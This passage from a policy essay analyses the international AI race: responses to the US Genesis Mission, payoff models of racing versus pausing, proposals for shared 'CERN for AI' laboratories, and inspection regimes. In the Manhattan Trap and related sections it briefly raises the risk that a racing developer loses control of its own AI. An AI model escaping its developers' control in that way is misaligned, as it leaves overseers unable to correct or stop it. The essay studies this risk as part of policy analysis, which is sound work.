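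Korean officials were worried about more than Genesis. In Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon*, participants at a meeting on K-Moonshot describe a "speed race" that includes the United States, China and global technology companies. South Korea would probably have spent more on AI for science anyway, but Genesis seems to have given it a model to copy and a reason to hurry.

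In Japan, by contrast, Genesis probably raised spending, but on a shared programme instead of a rival one. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) lists Genesis in a policy paper beside British and Chinese programmes, but its own discussions had begun six months before Trump's order. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency, the science ministry also described Genesis and the British strategy before announcing that it would seek a substantial budget increase. Japan then became the first country to join Genesis. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. to Collaborate on AI-Driven Scientific Development* (2026) reports that the Japanese and US governments will each contribute $500 million over five years.

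The European Union's plans cannot have been a reaction to Trump's order. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) reached the member states on 8 October, almost seven weeks before the order. By early November, the Commission had also announced that it wanted to double the AI spending of its main research programme to over €3 billion a year, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025).

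Genesis gave European campaigners a new argument. In Science|Business' *As Trump launches the Genesis Mission, experts ask*, the German AI professor Holger Hoos says that "the pressure is mounting" on Europe and others to act. But he and 28 other researchers published a call for a large multinational AI effort the same week, so they must have wanted one before they heard about Genesis.

### China's plans

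The evidence is weakest on the most important question, which is how China reacted. On 23 December 2025, a month after Trump's order, China launched an AI agent that can plan research, run simulations on a national network of supercomputers and write up the results. The headline of The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), reprinted from the South China Morning Post, describes the system as built "to take on" Genesis.

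The rest of the article undermines this claim. The network dates from 2023 and links over 30 computing centres, and the new agent supports nearly 100 kinds of scientific work. Nobody could have built all that in a month, although officials might have brought the launch forward. The article also describes Genesis as "Washington's answer" to AI+, a Chinese initiative of August 2025. It therefore presents each country as reacting to the other, but quotes no official from either country who says so.

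Chinese interest in AI for science is much older. Goodrich (2026), in *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy*, traces the term to a Chinese mathematician in 2018, the first specialised institution to 2021 and a national programme to March 2023. When the government announced that programme, Lee reported in the South China Morning Post that American export controls had made AI research more urgent for China. That suggests China was reacting to American restrictions on technology rather than to an American research programme.

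An earlier American programme did influence Chinese scientists. Goodrich reports that Xie Jianxin, a prominent materials scientist, credits the US Materials Genome Initiative with helping to draw unprecedented attention to the use of data and AI in his field. Beijing now has a centre for "materials genome engineering". This looks more like the spread of a good idea than an alarmed reaction.

China's latest five-year plan, which its legislature passed in March 2026, promises "extraordinary measures" to help the country lead in AI and other technologies. The plan came after Genesis, but the Communist Party's recommendations for it, published in October 2025, already included AI and nuclear fusion. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed an air of confidence in the plan. That confidence seems inconsistent with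 a panicked response to Genesis.

Chinese scholars have noticed how Americans describe Genesis, though. *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes it as "a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project". These scholars do not speak for the Chinese government, but if officials there read Genesis the same way, they would see a larger and more unified effort than American budgets suggest.

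There is no clear public evidence that China has changed a budget or deadline because of Genesis. It may have done so secretly, and a large new programme would probably take more than a year to appear. Private American companies give China a stronger reason to worry than Genesis does, because they own most of the computing power behind the American lead and would have built it without Genesis.

So far, the visible reactions to Genesis have come mainly from American allies. South Korea copied it and Japan joined it, while the European Union was already following its own plan. Their extra spending may speed up science, but it does little to increase the pressure on the United States and China to race each other.

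### Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

Genesis is a science programme, but some Americans want the government to pursue the most powerful AI directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and priority access to supplies.

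The case for such a programme has three premises. The first country to build AGI could gain a lasting military and economic advantage. China may get there first if the United States does not hurry. And private companies, which invest for profit, may not move fast enough or protect their work well enough on their own.

Genesis does not fit this description, since it has dozens of goals and AGI is not among them, whereas IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had only one. But the distinction may be getting less clear. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (October 2026) described the latest projects as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Applying AI to fusion or new materials is still very different from building a system that surpasses people at everything, but a foreign reader could easily miss the difference.

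### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, because a stronger reason to race also makes the race more dangerous. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. A country about to lose would then have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finishes. Both sides would also have a strong reason to neglect safety, which would make the winner more likely to lose control of its own AI. A government that did keep control would have so much power that its own citizens might be unable to restrain it.

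This alone does not show that countries would stop, because they might see the danger and still race for fear of being the only one to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when that fear would determine whether countries race. In its model, two states can race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, or pause to make the technology safe.

A simplified version with two equally advanced states shows how it works. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each state *C*. A state that races alone always finishes first, and otherwise each has an even chance. One state's expected payoffs are then:

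| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| **Race** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If *C* is 1, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *C* is 4, racing against a rival that pauses yields only 0.25, so the state would rather pause too. But if the rival races, pausing yields −0.6 and racing −0.175, so the state would rather race. Each state wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this a trust dilemma. The change from one dilemma to the other happens when *C* is about 2.3.

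Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma. If they are right, a national crash programme could cause the race it was meant to win, because the rival would conclude that the United States did not intend to pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would race anyway, so announcing the programme would matter much less. Which dilemma governments face depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with losing.

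Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have more reason to pause if winning matters less or if they are unsure that superintelligence is possible. A Manhattan Project for AI would probably reduce this uncertainty, because a government is unlikely to spend so much on something it considers impossible. But they also find cases where the leader prefers to pause and a laggard uses the pause to overtake it, as supporters of racing fear.

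The attack that Katzke and Futerman warn about may also be unlikely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless computer research. Their skepticism would make a race less likely to start a war, but it would also lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI and see less reason to pause.

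### Replies to the argument

Supporters of a national programme can answer that the race exists anyway. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this argument against a moratorium on superintelligence. It cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that the United States would give China "an enormous advantage" if it stopped alone.

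Alibaba's plans are good evidence of competition between companies, but weaker evidence that the Chinese state is in an all-out race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Instead of starting a crash programme or stopping its companies, the United States could let them continue. It would then keep much of its lead without giving China a new reason for alarm.

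A second reply is that central control could make development more secure and more careful. A government could put the work in guarded facilities, where foreign spies would find it harder to steal. If it merged the leading companies, they would no longer have to compete with each other. Soviet spies did steal the design of the bomb from the Manhattan Project's guarded laboratory at Los Alamos, but AI companies may be even easier to steal from.

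The case for merging a country's AI companies into one national project depends on how other countries react. Suppose that three American companies and one Chinese project each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The total risk is 34 percent. If the American government merges its three companies into one equally careful project, the total falls to 19 percent. But if the merger alarms China, and both remaining projects rush so much that the risk from each rises to 19 percent, the total is 34 percent again.

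Others object that state control would slow progress. IFP notes that private companies lead in AI for science and often have more computing power, talent and money than government researchers. Some company staff might leave if the government took over, and Congress might be slow to provide funding, as it has been with Genesis. People worried about losing control of AI might welcome a slower American project because it would leave more time for safety research. But a country that funded the programme in order to be first would end up further behind.

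A crash programme, like any public entrant, would need far more resources or a very long lead to be both faster and more careful than the companies. If the United States already had such a lead, it would have less need for a crash programme.

### The effects of race language

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that constant talk of a race could do harm even if nobody starts a Manhattan Project for AI. Governments that think they are in a race may have no patience for the long public discussions that safe development requires. Such talk could also help start a real race, in which developers cut corners on safety and countries are more likely to come into conflict.

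American policy since then fits the first of these warnings. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win the race. Companies have a reason to encourage this view. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would also help Meta. But the administration opposes many kinds of regulation, so it might have opposed AI regulation even without talk of a race.

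The second warning is harder to assess. Race language is now much more common in official documents than it was in 2018, and competition between the United States and China has intensified. But over the same period, AI became far more capable and the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. Either change could have intensified the competition even without the race language.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also suggested that governments could describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation. Trump's order does this in one sentence, which directs his science adviser to look for opportunities to work with other countries. That provision has already helped turn one possible imitator, Japan, into a partner. The order also requires strict vetting of outside users and compliance with export controls, so Chinese scientists are unlikely to get the same offer.

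## Would a shared international laboratory end the AI race?

Japan joined the Genesis Mission, a programme it might otherwise have copied. Some researchers want to apply the same idea to the most powerful AI by building a "CERN for AI". They use the name for at least three things. Two are laboratories, one to help Europe and its allies catch up and one to do only safety research. The third, the only one meant to end the race, is a joint project that would replace the leading developers' separate efforts.

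### Why Europe built CERN

CERN was, from the start, a way for Europe to compete. After the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States, and no European country could match American or Soviet research alone. Hoos and Irgens explain in *The European Commission is playing with words* that 12 countries founded CERN in 1954 to restore Europe's scientific strength and independence.

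The United States helped create CERN. In June 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi, who had worked at Los Alamos, proposed the UNESCO resolution supporting regional research laboratories. Seifert argues that American officials wanted to tie West Germany to its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that a joint laboratory without test reactors served both aims. Seifert calls this account "a patchwork of inferences", so it is weak evidence about American motives. If it is right, CERN was partly meant to dampen a weapons race by giving nuclear physicists other work, though France still tested a bomb in 1960.

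CERN did not end the competition in particle physics. The Soviet Union and its allies opened their own joint laboratory at Dubna in 1956. In 1983, physicists at CERN discovered the W and Z particles, and American physicists began planning a much larger machine, the Superconducting Super Collider, partly to regain the lead. Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. The United States then contributed $531 million to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012. The rivalry eased largely because the machines had become too expensive to duplicate.

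People who want a CERN for AI usually want to copy its pooled money, shared equipment, open results and ban on weapons work. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a European network of AI laboratories, add some features that are easier to overlook. A treaty secures CERN's funding for the long term, the money is entirely public, and each member country sends both a scientist and an official to the governing council.

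The low commercial value of CERN's findings probably made cooperation easier. A discovery like the Higgs boson can't be sold, and a country that hears about it a month late loses very little. CERN's most valuable invention, the World Wide Web, was an unexpected by-product that it gave away. An AI finding can be worth billions of dollars while it stays secret, so members of a joint AI laboratory would be tempted to withhold their best ideas. Cost is also less likely to make competitors collaborate on AI, because AI companies can fund their work by selling what they build, and no company could have paid for a collider that way.

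### A laboratory to catch up

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a detailed plan published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory that would develop "trustworthy" general-purpose AI and eventually become able to work at the frontier. Its first members would be countries in the EU and European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. At the prices the paper cites, that would buy roughly 310,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

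Like DARPA, the laboratory would pay outside researchers to do the less sensitive work, and it would keep the rest in secure facilities. At least 25 percent of its computing and staff budgets would go to foundational research, such as finding out how models work internally. The share for safety could be smaller than 25 percent, because foundational research also includes making AI systems reason more reliably, which would make them more capable.

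Access to the laboratory's models would depend on how dangerous they were:

1. At first, it would release its models openly.
2. If a model were too dangerous for open release, approved companies could license it.
3. If even licensing were too risky, the laboratory would run the model itself and sell access.

The laboratory would therefore look less like CERN the closer it got to the frontier. Its legal form would also differ. CERN took about four and a half years to go from a proposal in 1949 to a ratified treaty, which Petropoulos and colleagues consider far too slow for AI. They prefer an EU "joint undertaking". Europe's supercomputing partnership took this form and was running ten months after it was proposed. A joint undertaking is faster to set up than a treaty organisation but less protected if political support shifts.

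In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership among a wider group of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that such countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind without them. A partnership would let them share rapidly rising costs. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost about $21 billion.

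The proposal does not name the founding members or set a total budget, and it lets the founders set the rules on access. It concedes that the partnership could not match American spending soon, and suggests betting on new methods instead. To show that the partnership could find enough researchers, it reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But the 87 include foreigners who already work for American companies, which weakens this evidence. The partnership is also expected to help members "strengthen their military capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with CERN's ban on weapons work.

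In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo think middle powers should share an open model one or two tiers behind the frontier, rather than aim for the frontier itself, so that no provider can lock them in or cut them off. Customers can switch models easily, and the paper gives prices of $1.15 per million output tokens for a popular Chinese open model and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

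Garicano and Saa-Requejo's plan would add no competitor at the frontier, but its purpose is "to keep that race competitive", not to slow it. A follower that releases its models openly limits what leaders can charge for old models, which makes leading less profitable but gives leaders more reason to release new models quickly. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the leading developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its revenue trying to stay ahead and needed a rescue by 1980.

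### What the European Commission has launched

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a body like CERN in her plans for her second term. Friends of Europe's *A "watershed" moment* gives its official name as the European AI Research Council. In February 2025, she said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission wrote in its plan for AI gigafactories, quoted by AIwire (2025), that they were inspired by "the ambition that underlies CERN". In July 2026, the Commission invited bids for seven of them, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

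Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They describe its AI for science programme as largely a bundle of research grants, and gigafactories are computing centres. Neither is an independent laboratory with its own treaty and long-term funding.

The Commission has also backed a single large model. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced that a group led by the Italian company Domyn would build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The competition asked for more than 400 billion parameters, almost six times as many as the larger version of Switzerland's Apertus. The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* puts the public support at up to 2.5 percent of the European supercomputing partnership's capacity for one year.

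A new project, EFAI, comes closer to being a laboratory. Seven European countries launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes it as a non-profit laboratory with public computing time and €800 million in private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives its initial funding as over €1 billion and its expected start as the second quarter of 2027.

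Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article written by AI, reports that EFAI will get 100 million GPU hours a year and study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. If that figure is right, EFAI could run about 11,000 chips continuously. With chips like the H100, it could train a GPT-4-scale model almost seven times a year. But 11,000 chips is only about 4 percent of the number the Centre for Future Generations' plan would buy.

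EFAI is therefore unlikely to become a frontier competitor by outspending others. It could still speed up the race by publishing a better method for the leading companies to use.

### A laboratory confined to safety

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes work a safety laboratory could do as one stage of a larger plan. Companies would look for flaws in each other's models and agree on common rules for when it is safe to build a more capable one. Scientists from around the world would study the inner workings of the most advanced models through special interfaces or on site, so developers would not have to release the weights.

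A laboratory that did only this would be much cheaper than a frontier developer. If its budget equaled the 25 percent share that Petropoulos and colleagues reserve for foundational research, it would need about €8 billion over three years. That is still more than 30 times the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

Safety is the part of AI research that most resembles particle physics, because many of its findings bring little profit to a company that keeps them secret. Rivals should therefore find safety research easier to share than capability research. A shared safety laboratory could admit China and publish most of its results, although it would have to report flaws in particular systems privately before publishing them. The existing network of safety institutes runs joint tests, but it has no common laboratory and China is not a member.

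A shared laboratory would not require anyone to stop racing, which makes it easier to create but limits what it can achieve. Developers might use its findings to go faster. In Gan's model they do, and this cancels at most about a third of the benefit. The laboratory would also depend on companies for access to their best models. If it hired safety researchers away from those companies, it could weaken safety work where the most dangerous systems are.

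### A joint project to replace the race

Brundage's full plan is for companies and countries to combine their most advanced work into one civilian project. They would first develop chips and data centres that are very hard to steal from or tamper with, then do joint safety research. Only after that would they pool their computing power and secret methods to build AI far beyond human level. Finally, they would distribute the benefits by giving everyone some access to the most capable system and freer access to weaker versions.

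The United States would ideally lead from the beginning, along with close allies and the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment. Brundage thinks the project could not postpone the question of China for long, and hopes that every country would eventually join. He gives no budget. Members would increase their contributions in small steps. For example, one company might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 percent. If the second company broke its promise, the first would have risked little.

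| | Catch-up laboratory | Safety laboratory | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | European countries and partners, or a wider group of bridge powers | Potentially any country, including rivals | The United States and allies at first, eventually everyone |
| Budget | €30–35 billion over three years for the European version | About €8 billion over three years, on the assumption above | Not specified |
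| Access to results | Open at first, then restricted as models become more dangerous | Mostly published | Limited for the best system, freer for weaker ones |
| Likely effect on pace | Faster | Somewhat faster, if developers take more risks | Able to slow down for safety, but faster once members pool their work |
| Likely effect on safety effort | More in total, but rivals may cut theirs | More shared research | More, with less pressure to cut corners |
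| Frontier competitors | One more if it succeeds | No change | One, plus any that stay outside |

Brundage expects AI capabilities to advance faster once members of the joint project combine their computers and ideas, because each company knows things that the others do not. The advantage is that a project far ahead of everyone else could pause if its safety research fell behind.

How long a shared laboratory could pause would depend on which countries stayed outside it. Abecassis and colleagues cite data from October 2025 that put American computing power at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, the other G7 countries' at 79,000 and China's at 231,000. If the G7 countries pooled all of theirs without China and then stopped adding more, they would start with five times as much as China. If China doubled its computing power every year, it would catch up in a little over two years. If it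 doubled every five months, as the compute used for notable AI models has been doing, it would catch up in about one year. Better Chinese methods, or stolen ones, would shorten the pause further.

A single project would also concentrate a great deal of power. Brundage suggests keeping the computers together but spreading control of them among governments and the public. Even then, a member with a secret project of its own could exploit the voting rules by voting for delays and using the time to catch up. He proposes giving some decisions to randomly selected people, who would have no such interest.

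### One more competitor

One objection to a catch-up laboratory is that it would add a competitor to a race that already has too many. In most models of AI races, a new competitor raises the total risk unless it is unusually careful and makes others more careful too. A laboratory created to escape dependence on foreign AI would also find it hard to stop while foreign companies kept going.

Petropoulos and colleagues reply that a public laboratory with strict safety rules could set an example and start a "race to the top". Abecassis and colleagues add that companies might have to behave better to keep scarce researchers who would prefer to work for a responsible project. This is plausible if the project can offer as much computing power as the companies do, but a laboratory that is far behind would struggle to attract these researchers.

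Supporters of a catch-up laboratory also argue that countries with a frontier model would have more influence over international rules. Those countries probably would, but they would also have more to lose from rules that restricted their model. There is a much stronger case for the laboratory as a way to secure access to AI than as a way to slow the race.

### Getting rivals to stop

A shared international laboratory could greatly reduce racing pressure, but only if the leading developers gave up their separate efforts. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were in place.

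Brundage accepts that his plan resembles this one and might fail in the same way. But he points out that companies rather than armies are developing AI, and that AI depends on a very concentrated supply chain. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine, costing about $100 million, that is essential for producing the most advanced chips. Corporate control of AI may not help much, because shareholders could resist giving up a valuable lead as strongly as generals would. Competition law could also hinder the plan, and Brundage suspects that governments would have to grant special permission.

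He suggests contracts that take effect only when enough developers have signed. Suppose five developers each promise to move a fifth of their chips to the joint project, but only if all five sign. Then none of them can end up disarming alone. In a trust dilemma, where each would rather stop if it knew the others had stopped, such a contract might be nearly enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer could still gain by signing and secretly continuing to race, so the contract would also need inspectors.

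### Inspection as an alternative

If a joint project needs inspectors anyway, governments could start with inspections and leave the laboratory for later. They would agree on limits for the most dangerous AI development and create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. Developers could keep their companies and most of their secrets. Supporters of this approach argue that the main thing missing is enforcement, which another research centre cannot provide.

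International oversight of frontier AI has growing political support. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Unlike a shared laboratory, such a body would oversee existing competitors without adding another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fast detection of a rival's behaviour makes restraint stable, as long as the rivals would rather stop together than race.

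Inspection also has weaknesses. The nuclear test ban that governments signed in 1963 left out underground tests, mainly because they could not agree on inspections. Inspectors can also miss undeclared work, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did in Iraq before 1991. AI training may be harder to recognise than nuclear work, because the same chips can run ordinary services, and better training methods reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. A limit on AI development also would not by itself produce the safety research that might one day make the limit unnecessary.

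Supporters of a shared laboratory can therefore answer that it would complement inspection. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a system in which the largest training runs happen in one joint facility and an international agency monitors everyone else's computing. Only countries that accept verifiable rules could import large numbers of advanced chips. Those that joined would also share the resulting models, much as countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear technology.

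The threat of losing chip imports works only while a country cannot make enough advanced chips itself. China is building its own supply chain, so the threat will become less effective at persuading it to accept inspection.
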